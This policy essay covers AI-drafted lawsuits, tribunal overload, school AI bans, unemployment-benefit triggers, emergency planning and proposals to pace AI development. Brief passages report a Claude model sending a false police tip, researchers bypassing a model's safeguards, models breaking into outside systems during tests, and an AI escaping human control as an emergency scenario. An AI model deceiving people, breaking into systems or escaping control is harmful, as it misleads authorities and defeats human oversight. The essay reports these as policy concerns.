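In civil rights cases, where plaintiffs usually have to write a complaint from scratch, the share suing without a lawyer rose from an average of 26% before 2023 to 38% in 2025. In California's small-claims courts, where the complaint is a one-page form, filings did not rise. This difference is consistent with AI having made drafting easier, but the evidence is indirect.

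*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) scored 12,842 complaints from people without lawyers on features common in AI writing, such as sentences of similar length. After ChatGPT's release, the share of AI-like complaints rose by 13.9 percentage points among those written from scratch and by 4.3 points among those on standard forms.

Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 lawsuits a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 afterwards, so the increase makes up more than a third of the later total. A smaller share of the later lawsuits show signs of AI use in their text. Either many people use AI in ways that leave no trace in the text, or something else is also increasing the number of lawsuits.

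AI detectors are also unreliable on legal writing. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their own method using documents in which AI had invented legal citations. They found signs of AI in more than a third of the complaints they examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a similar share in San Francisco and notes that the figures exclude debt-collection cases.

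People use AI to write lawsuits. This has probably increased the number of lawsuits, but nobody has measured by how much.

Judges' extra work comes mostly at the start of a case. Cohen-Sasson found that AI-like complaints cited more law than other freely written ones, but judges dismissed 61% of them, compared with 54% of the others. Nearly half of the AI-like cases ended before the defendant answered. The plaintiffs in these cases were more likely to be suing for the first time, at least in this sample, so a few habitual litigants do not explain the pattern. Their win rate was no better than other plaintiffs', but if it stays the same while more people sue, more people with valid claims will win.

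### Australia's workplace tribunal

Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles unfair dismissal claims and other workplace disputes, is a clear example of capacity failure. It received just over 30,000 applications a year until around 2023, then 40,190 in 2023–24 and 44,075 in 2024–25, according to Dynamic Business. The Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) reports 44,039 in the first ten months of 2025–26. At that rate, the full-year total would be almost 53,000.

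QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals 'perfect storm' as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026) reports that the Commission's workload is 75% higher than three years ago and that it must cut its budget by about 11%. If the budget had otherwise stayed level, the Commission would have about half as much money per case as before. Temporary staff helped unemployment offices in 2020 because new claims eventually fell, but applications to the Commission may never return to their old level.

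iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reports that the Commission's president, Adam Hatcher, calls it "the only reasonable inference" that AI is the main cause of its heavy caseload. Hatcher first suspected AI because so many applications used the same kind of language. In a test, a chatbot took less than ten minutes to prepare a claim from a partly invented story about his dismissal, and suggested he could expect $15,000 to $40,000.

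The growth in applications has been in the Commission's traditional types of case, Hatcher points out in *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?*, a briefing from the law firm HFW. This is a good argument against another possible cause, a series of reforms since 2022 that gave the Commission more kinds of dispute to decide. The timing still raises some doubt about AI's role, because applications jumped by roughly 30% in 2023–24, when Zhang and colleagues found that AI had only a small effect in American courts. AI probably explains more of the recent growth than of that first jump.

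### Schools that had to decide before the evidence arrived

Schools also relied on the effort that writing required. Teachers set essays so that students will think about the subject, and a finished essay used to be reasonable evidence that they had. A student can now submit an AI-written essay without thinking about the subject, but AI can also explain a topic to a student who has nobody else to ask.

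In September 2026 the two largest American school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026).

A Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52, about 3%, that could test whether AI helped or harmed learning. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports that students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

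The districts could hardly have waited for better evidence, because students were already using AI and setting no rules would in effect have allowed it. The review gives some support for rules that distinguish between uses, which a general ban doesn't do. But a teacher with 30 students can't easily check whether each one is asking for an explanation or an answer, and a ban is much simpler to enforce in a classroom, though less effective at home. If AI tutoring turns out to work well, a ban will most hurt students whose parents can't provide it themselves.

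School bans on AI tools are easy to reverse. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks in January 2023 and reversed the decision four months later. Research is slower, and the results of a one-year trial would describe a product that was already outdated. Findings about how students learn, such as whether explanations help them more than answers, should stay useful for longer.

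A district could produce some of this evidence by introducing a restriction in randomly chosen schools first and comparing their results with those of the other schools. Comparing New York's middle schools with its high schools, which the ban does not cover, would show little because 13-year-olds and 15-year-olds differ in too many other ways.

### What an overloaded office can do

Offices have four main ways to cope with a flood of AI-written documents, and each harms different people.

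| Response | What it does | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | Stops a few people from taking most of the staff's time | People with several genuine cases |
| Fee | Replaces a cost in effort with a cost in money | People who can't easily pay |
| Identity check | Stops one sender from posing as many | People without documents or with reason to stay anonymous |
| AI-assisted handling | Lets the same staff deal with more cases | People with unusual cases that the software misreads |

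Submission caps work better for arXiv than they would for a court, which can't reasonably refuse someone's third lawsuit just because they have already filed two. A researcher can wait until next month to post a third paper, though Avasthi (2026) objects that even rejected papers count toward the cap and that volunteers' free time now limits how fast science gets published.

Judges can restrict individuals who abuse the system. In November 2026 a Florida appeals court prohibited a disbarred lawyer from filing documents in his own case without a lawyer, after he had allegedly flooded a trial court with AI-generated filings (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). But courts have to consider each restriction separately, and restricting a few prolific filers would do little about a large number of first-time plaintiffs.

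Fees would have to be high to replace the lost effort. In the tenant's case, the court would have to charge $1,200 to bring the smallest claim worth filing back up to $15,000. American federal courts already charge $405, which they waive for people who can't afford it. Cohen-Sasson's figures show that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42% to 36% after ChatGPT's release, so roughly three-quarters of the growth came from people without a waiver, whom the existing fee evidently did not deter. A much higher fee would probably reduce the number of cases but would be hardest on people who earn slightly too much for a waiver.

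Identity checks could stop someone from sending a public consultation thousands of responses under invented names. They do little for courts, where the plaintiffs are mostly real people with weak claims. Some services can't use them at all. A frightened witness, for example, may be willing to contact the police only anonymously.

A Claude model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police, and Anthropic took two months to report it. The tip did little damage because it ended up in spam. But a spam filter can keep false tips from detectives without alerting anyone that AI systems have started sending them, and a stricter filter would also discard more genuine tips.

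The Fair Work Commission is trying to handle cases faster. In a trial, staff contact both sides within 14 days, often before the employer has replied, and early results suggest that many cases can end quickly this way. The Commission is also developing an AI tool to check workplace agreements for problems before a member decides whether to approve them, and is considering an AI voice agent for its helpline. Its draft guidance would require applicants to disclose their use of AI (Hatcher, 2026, *President's statement*). Disclosure would produce better data on AI's role but would not reduce the number of applications.

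Courts and tribunals will probably adopt AI more slowly than the people who write to them. Anyone can start using a chatbot immediately, but a court must first buy a system, test it and decide what a judge may delegate to it.

A simpler option is to use shorter forms, which are faster to read. The small-claims figures also suggest that AI adds few cases where drafting was already easy. But replacing a long complaint with a form makes it easier to sue without AI, which could bring in more cases. If a form halves the time a clerk spends on each case, the court saves time only if the number of cases less than doubles.

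## Policies prepared in advance: triggers, emergency plans and limits on pace

A legislature that starts designing a new benefit after layoffs begin will probably finish too late, though smaller changes, such as a tribunal shortening its forms, can be made during a surge. Congress can write a rule in advance that extends benefits automatically when unemployment reaches a set level, and agencies can arrange the staff and legal powers they would need in an emergency. Governments and AI companies can also try to slow AI down so that other policies have time to catch up.

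### The American trigger for longer benefits

The United States has had an automatic trigger for extending unemployment benefits since 1970. Its Extended Benefits programme gives up to 13 more weeks of payments to people who have used up their regular unemployment insurance, according to the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Extended Benefits*. Some states pay up to 20 extra weeks when unemployment is extremely high. The federal government normally covers half the cost.

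Under the rule in the Department of Labor's *Federal-State Unemployment Compensation Program* (2016), every state must start paying when

I₀ ≥ 5% and I₀ ≥ 1.2 × (I₁ + I₂) / 2,

where I₀ is the insured unemployment rate over the latest 13 weeks, and I₁ and I₂ are the rates for the same weeks one and two years earlier. The insured rate is the number of people claiming regular benefits divided by the number of workers the insurance covers. The second condition stops the programme from running permanently in a state where unemployment is always high.

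States may add a test based on the total unemployment rate, which counts everyone who is looking for work. A state that opts in pays extended benefits when this rate averages at least 6.5% over three months and is at least 110% of its level in the same months of either of the previous two years, according to People's Policy Project's *States Should Activate Extended Benefit Triggers* (2021).

Suppose a state has a labour force of 5.5 million, and its unemployment insurance covers 5 million of them. At first, 220,000 people are unemployed and 60,000 are claiming benefits. Then firms start laying off an extra 20,000 office workers every month because of AI. Each worker claims benefits for 26 weeks and takes 13 months to find another job, about as long as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

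| End of month | Extra unemployed | Extra people claiming | Total rate | Insured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| 6 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 6.2% | 3.6% |
| 8 | 160,000 | 120,000 | 6.9% | 3.6% |
| 13 | 260,000 | 120,000 | 8.7% | 3.6% |

The insured rate stops rising after six months, because from then on as many people run out of benefits as start claiming. It never reaches 5%, so the compulsory trigger never fires, even though unemployment has more than doubled and 140,000 of the laid-off workers have no benefits left. The optional test is met in month eight, when 40,000 people have already run out of benefits. Even the longest extension would give them 46 weeks of benefits in total for a job search of 56 weeks.

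Something similar happened during the pandemic. In November 2020 Arkansas had a total unemployment rate of 7.3%, about twice its level in the previous two years, but an insured unemployment rate of only 3.1%. Alabama's rates were 6.7% and 2%. The Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020* (2020) shows that extended benefits had already ended in both states. The benefits would have continued if the states had adopted the optional test.

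The insured unemployment rate leaves out anyone who has moved from regular benefits to an extension programme. *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States* explains that extended benefits can therefore switch off even if the total number of claimants stays the same. The rate also leaves out graduates who have never had a job, and freelancers. Some eligible workers don't apply because the rules confuse them or the application is too complicated, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*.

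If the jobs never come back, the comparison with earlier years can end the extra benefits while unemployment is still high. If layoffs continue at the same pace and unemployment in the example stays at 8.7%, the optional test ends the benefits about three years after the layoffs began, because unemployment is no longer 10% higher than in either of the previous two years. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress temporarily let states look back three years instead of two, but that only delays the cutoff. *Extended Benefit Triggers*, a 1994 study, found that these comparisons have a major effect on how many people get help after their regular benefits run out.

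### Better indicators

Congress could make the total-unemployment test compulsory and drop the comparison with earlier years. In the example, this would keep benefits going after the third year but would still start them two months late.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic benchmarks* would act sooner. One of its tiers starts when unemployment reaches 5% or 1.3 times its previous minimum, which in the example happens in month three, before anyone runs out of benefits. Benefits would shrink again only if the share of prime-age adults with a job was also rising. This safeguard is sensible because unemployment can fall when people give up looking for work, as it did in November 2026. But "prime-age" normally means 25 to 54, so the safeguard would miss most of the young workers for whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest effect.

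More sensitive triggers also give more false alarms. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending people money automatically when the three-month average of unemployment rises half a percentage point above its low of the past year. That rule would also have fired in month three of the example. It fired in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed. A false alarm costs little when the trigger only extends unemployment benefits, since few people use the extra weeks when jobs are plentiful. It would cost much more if the trigger sent a cheque to every household.

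An unemployment trigger doesn't work if AI mainly cuts pay, as it does in one version of Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. In its framework for US economic policy, Anthropic (2026) uses unemployment as the main trigger but recommends also watching wages, underemployment, labour force participation and workers' share of national income. Congress would have to decide how to combine them. If any of three indicators could trigger the policy, and each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, a false alarm would occur about one year in seven. Requiring all three would nearly eliminate false alarms, but the policy would miss a shock that affected only pay.

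The best indicator may depend on the policy. Rising unemployment could automatically extend jobless benefits, while falling pay in occupations exposed to AI could require the Labor Department to report to Congress within 30 days with an already drafted bill. Nobody yet has enough experience with wage triggers to rely on one to release large sums.

A trigger saves the time it takes to decide on benefits, but states still need time to pay them. The states that met their deadlines least often in 2020 would need new computer systems as much as a new formula. *AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, proposes making unemployment insurance a national programme with automatic triggers. That would end the differences between states, but moving 53 systems into one during a surge in claims would be a bad idea.

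### Income and job support in a mild or a severe shock

The think tank Equitable Growth concludes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports, that support should match the scale of the disruption, arrive quickly and let workers choose their own way forward (*Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, 2026). Its later *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of job losses is no excuse for doing nothing now.

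Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts the many competing proposals by what they are meant to do:

- Brakes slow down automation, for example by requiring a person to do certain jobs.
- Steers push employers or workers towards less vulnerable choices, such as training for nursing or the building trades.
- Buffers reduce the harm to people who lose work, mainly through income support and retraining.
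- Shifts change the role of paid work, for example through a shorter week or public ownership of shares in AI companies.

Some states have already passed laws that could slow the replacement of workers by AI. In 2025 Illinois prohibited using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. California requires human judgement in some decisions about health insurance, and other states have passed similar laws. But Brookings points out that relatively few people make such high-stakes decisions, so these laws would not protect livelihoods on a large scale. Unions could negotiate broader limits, as Hollywood's screenwriters did in 2023, but fewer than 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, and workers in the jobs most exposed to AI are the least likely to be members.

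Steering people towards nursing and the building trades would be useful in almost any future, because both have long-standing shortages. It would work less well in a sudden shock, because a displaced analyst would need years to qualify as a nurse, and the vacancies would fill long before millions of office workers had retrained.

The table gives a rough assessment of how several proposals would do in a mild shock, with unemployment near 5%, and a severe one, with unemployment above 10% and few office jobs to return to.

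| Proposal | Mild shock | Severe shock |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic extension of unemployment insurance | Cheap, because few people need it | Helps at once, but many job searches outlast it |
| Monthly payments after benefits run out | Cheap, because few people qualify | Holds up if the government can find the money |
| Wage insurance | Gets people back to work sooner | Helps only those who find a job |
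| Training linked to specific employers | Works well for a limited number | Too few vacancies |
| Laws reserving work for people | Keep some services expensive | Protect the listed jobs and few others |
| Investment accounts for everyone | Slowly build savings | Far too small unless they started decades earlier |

The first two hold up best under both. Anthropic suggests monthly payments for displaced workers whose unemployment insurance has run out and for new graduates who have searched for some time without finding a job. These payments would reach people whom unemployment insurance excludes. At $1,500 a month, helping half a million people would cost $9 billion a year. Helping 8 million would cost $144 billion, less than 3% of the cost of paying everyone $15,000 a year. Officials would have to check eligibility, so the payments would still depend on offices that can handle a surge in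 applications.

Investment accounts do worst in a sudden shock. A $10,000 account that grew by 7% a year would hold about $14,000 after five years, enough to replace a few months of an ordinary wage. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts grow slowly and do not cushion job losses in the near term. The company has an interest in proposals that let AI spread and compensate people afterwards, though it says it would support rules to slow displacement if unemployment approached 10%.

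Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* estimates the cost of a new form of insurance against disruption from AI. Insurance spreads the cost well when only a small share of workers lose their jobs each year. But if four times as many people claim for twice as long, any such scheme costs eight times as much, so a plan that is affordable in a mild shock may need federal borrowing in a severe one.

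Some writers doubt the case for special programmes. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* points out that AI did not replace radiologists as predicted, so help for them would have gone to the wrong people. It recommends strengthening general programmes that work for any shock. This is probably right about who should qualify, but less convincing about how long help should last, because unemployment insurance is designed on the assumption that most people will find similar work within months.

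Solon, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, and Gramm, a former US senator, argue that past efforts to cushion such transitions did little for the workers and raised costs for everyone else, and that a larger safety net could leave millions idle. Their criticism fits much government retraining, but not the American wage insurance scheme, which covered its own costs. The evidence on idleness is weaker than they suggest. Studies that Anthropic cites found that longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work after 2008 or during the pandemic. However, most of those people had old jobs or similar ones to return to. Paying an accountant to wait for accounting work could do real harm if the work never returns, which is a good reason for benefits to fall gradually towards a basic level instead of staying tied to the person's old salary for years.

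GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* warns that overreacting could waste resources and underpreparing could leave workers without support, and recommends policies that can grow with AI's effects. Automatic benefit extensions and payments after benefits run out can both grow this way, while a permanent new retraining agency would cost nearly as much in a quiet year as in a bad one.

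### Preparing for an emergency

A dangerous model may require a decision within hours, whereas income support can wait a few weeks. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) assesses whether the US government could detect and respond to three emergencies: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign power stealing a powerful model, and users getting around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. It uses methods from counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where officials also have to prepare without knowing what will happen or when.

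Two of these emergencies came close to happening in 2026. Amazon's researchers bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, although the danger was cyberattacks rather than biological weapons, and several companies' models broke into outside systems during tests. A response plan could have defined in advance how serious a bypass has to be before officials step in, who must assess the evidence, and how a company can appeal.

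Mengesha's criticism that AI safety policies neglect response applies here. Companies have an incentive to prevent accidents that would damage their reputation, but much of the benefit of a shared emergency plan goes to competitors and the public, so each company and agency may leave the work to others. A government could solve this by requiring developers to join regular exercises and keep an emergency contact with the authority to switch a model off. Both requirements would cost little if no emergency occurred.

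Preparing extra staff costs more, but it can greatly shorten a backlog. RAND has proposed a reserve of critical workers, and a benefits office could use the same idea. The office in the first section could handle 1,000 cases a week, received 3,000 a week for ten weeks, and then needed 100 weeks to clear its backlog of 20,000. If trained reservists had doubled its capacity from the first day, the backlog would have reached 10,000. With the reservists still working and demand back at 800 a week, the office would have cleared it in just over eight weeks.

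The reservists could be former caseworkers who take a short refresher course every year. If each cost $5,000 a year, 100 reservists would cost $500,000, compared with perhaps $8 million for 100 permanent staff. The main difficulty is that the next surge may need different skills, and former caseworkers can't investigate a runaway AI agent. A reserve could also take over work that an agency has handed to AI if the government or the developer suddenly withdraws the model. Fable was unavailable for 19 days in June, which would be a long time for an office whose staff had forgotten how to work without it.

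Insurance is another way to prepare. Carpenter proposes pricing severe AI risks the way terrorism risks are priced. Many American insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share the largest losses with them. The government now pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible, and total coverage is capped at $100 billion a year. Under a similar system for AI, insurers could charge careful developers less, which would reward good testing before anything went wrong.

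However, insurers have little data for estimating how likely an AI catastrophe is, and one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. The terrorism scheme also charges insurers no premium in advance for the government's share of losses. Copying it for AI would leave taxpayers covering the most extreme risks for free and give developers less reason to avoid them. Insurance is probably more useful for accidents that cost billions than for a loss of control that no payment could put right.

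### Slowing AI down to gain time

All these preparations would be easier if AI improved more slowly. Over the 30 months that a new benefit normally takes to set up, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about 320-fold at the recent pace, but only 18-fold at half that pace. A single six-month pause would help such a slow reform much less, though it could be enough to finish testing a model or repair the most exposed software.

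Limits on automation slow the adoption of AI rather than the growth of its capabilities. A law that kept human claims handlers in their jobs would help a labour ministry but not a cybersecurity agency, because criminals would ignore it. Limits on AI development would help both by slowing capability growth, but they are much harder to agree on.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, *The Next Web* reported. As a yardstick they suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to each of the *N* tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is

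exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure takes little computation and gives a single number, which makes it attractive for an agreement between competitors.

Four days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it as the measure would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its attempts at tasks. Such training can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its ability to predict ordinary text. The EU's threshold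 for training computation has a similar weakness.

Kaplan's objection to using perplexity alone is strong, but any single measure would have gaps. A limit based on several measures, including secret tests of a model's ability to hack and do AI research, would be harder to evade. Companies would then need to trust whoever ran the tests, and a government body would be a better choice than a competitor.

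An agreement among companies also raises an antitrust problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported.

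The subscribers have to show that an agreement existed. Executives who separately say that slower progress would be wise have not necessarily agreed to anything, and American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. But an actual agreement to delay products would be legally risky even if its purpose was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, low prices would lead to dangerous buildings.

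A law that imposed the same limits on every developer would largely avoid this problem. It would also address the commercial problem that a company that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about AI in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could safely allow companies to share information about dangerous flaws, but it would be much less likely to permit an agreement on when to release models.

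One argument against delay is the lost output. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, AI raises GDP by 8.3% by the start of 2030. Delaying every step towards that increase by a year would cost roughly $2.7 trillion over the period, in an economy of today's size. Delay would also postpone medical advances and AI tools that repair software. These losses matter most if AI turns out to be manageable, because the delay would then have achieved very little.

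Foreign competition is a more immediate objection. The best Chinese open models are only months behind the American leaders, so an American pause longer than that could put China ahead. A limit that included China would need a way to check compliance, and the AI Futures Project found that much of the technology for this is missing. Slowing down for a few weeks to fix a known problem is therefore much easier to defend than a pause of several years.

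Governments also have to use the time that a delay gives them. More than three years after Exercise Cygnus, Britain had not finished acting on most of its lessons. A delay would be easier to justify if it had a list of tasks and an end date, for example six months to repair the software that hospitals and power companies depend on.

### Whether a crisis would produce good policy

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that a shock does not by itself produce good policy, though some people expect governments to act once AI causes a serious enough one. The American response to the pandemic largely supports him. Congress spent enormous sums on a flat supplement to unemployment benefits and on cover for the self-employed, which used rules borrowed from a programme for victims of natural disasters. Both measures were temporary, and unemployment insurance stayed much as it had been.

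A shock can get a good policy passed if somebody has already prepared it. Officials drafted the basis of Britain's Coronavirus Act after the Cygnus pandemic exercise, and it might never have become law without the pandemic. Public anger about AI layoffs could likewise get a better unemployment trigger through Congress, which has not passed one despite decades of proposals.

But AI could change a great deal between the drafting and the crisis. A bill written in 2027 for laid-off software developers might not suit a shock in 2029 that mainly cut the pay of nurses and lawyers. Officials would have to revise the draft every few months, even in years when ministers had no interest in it.
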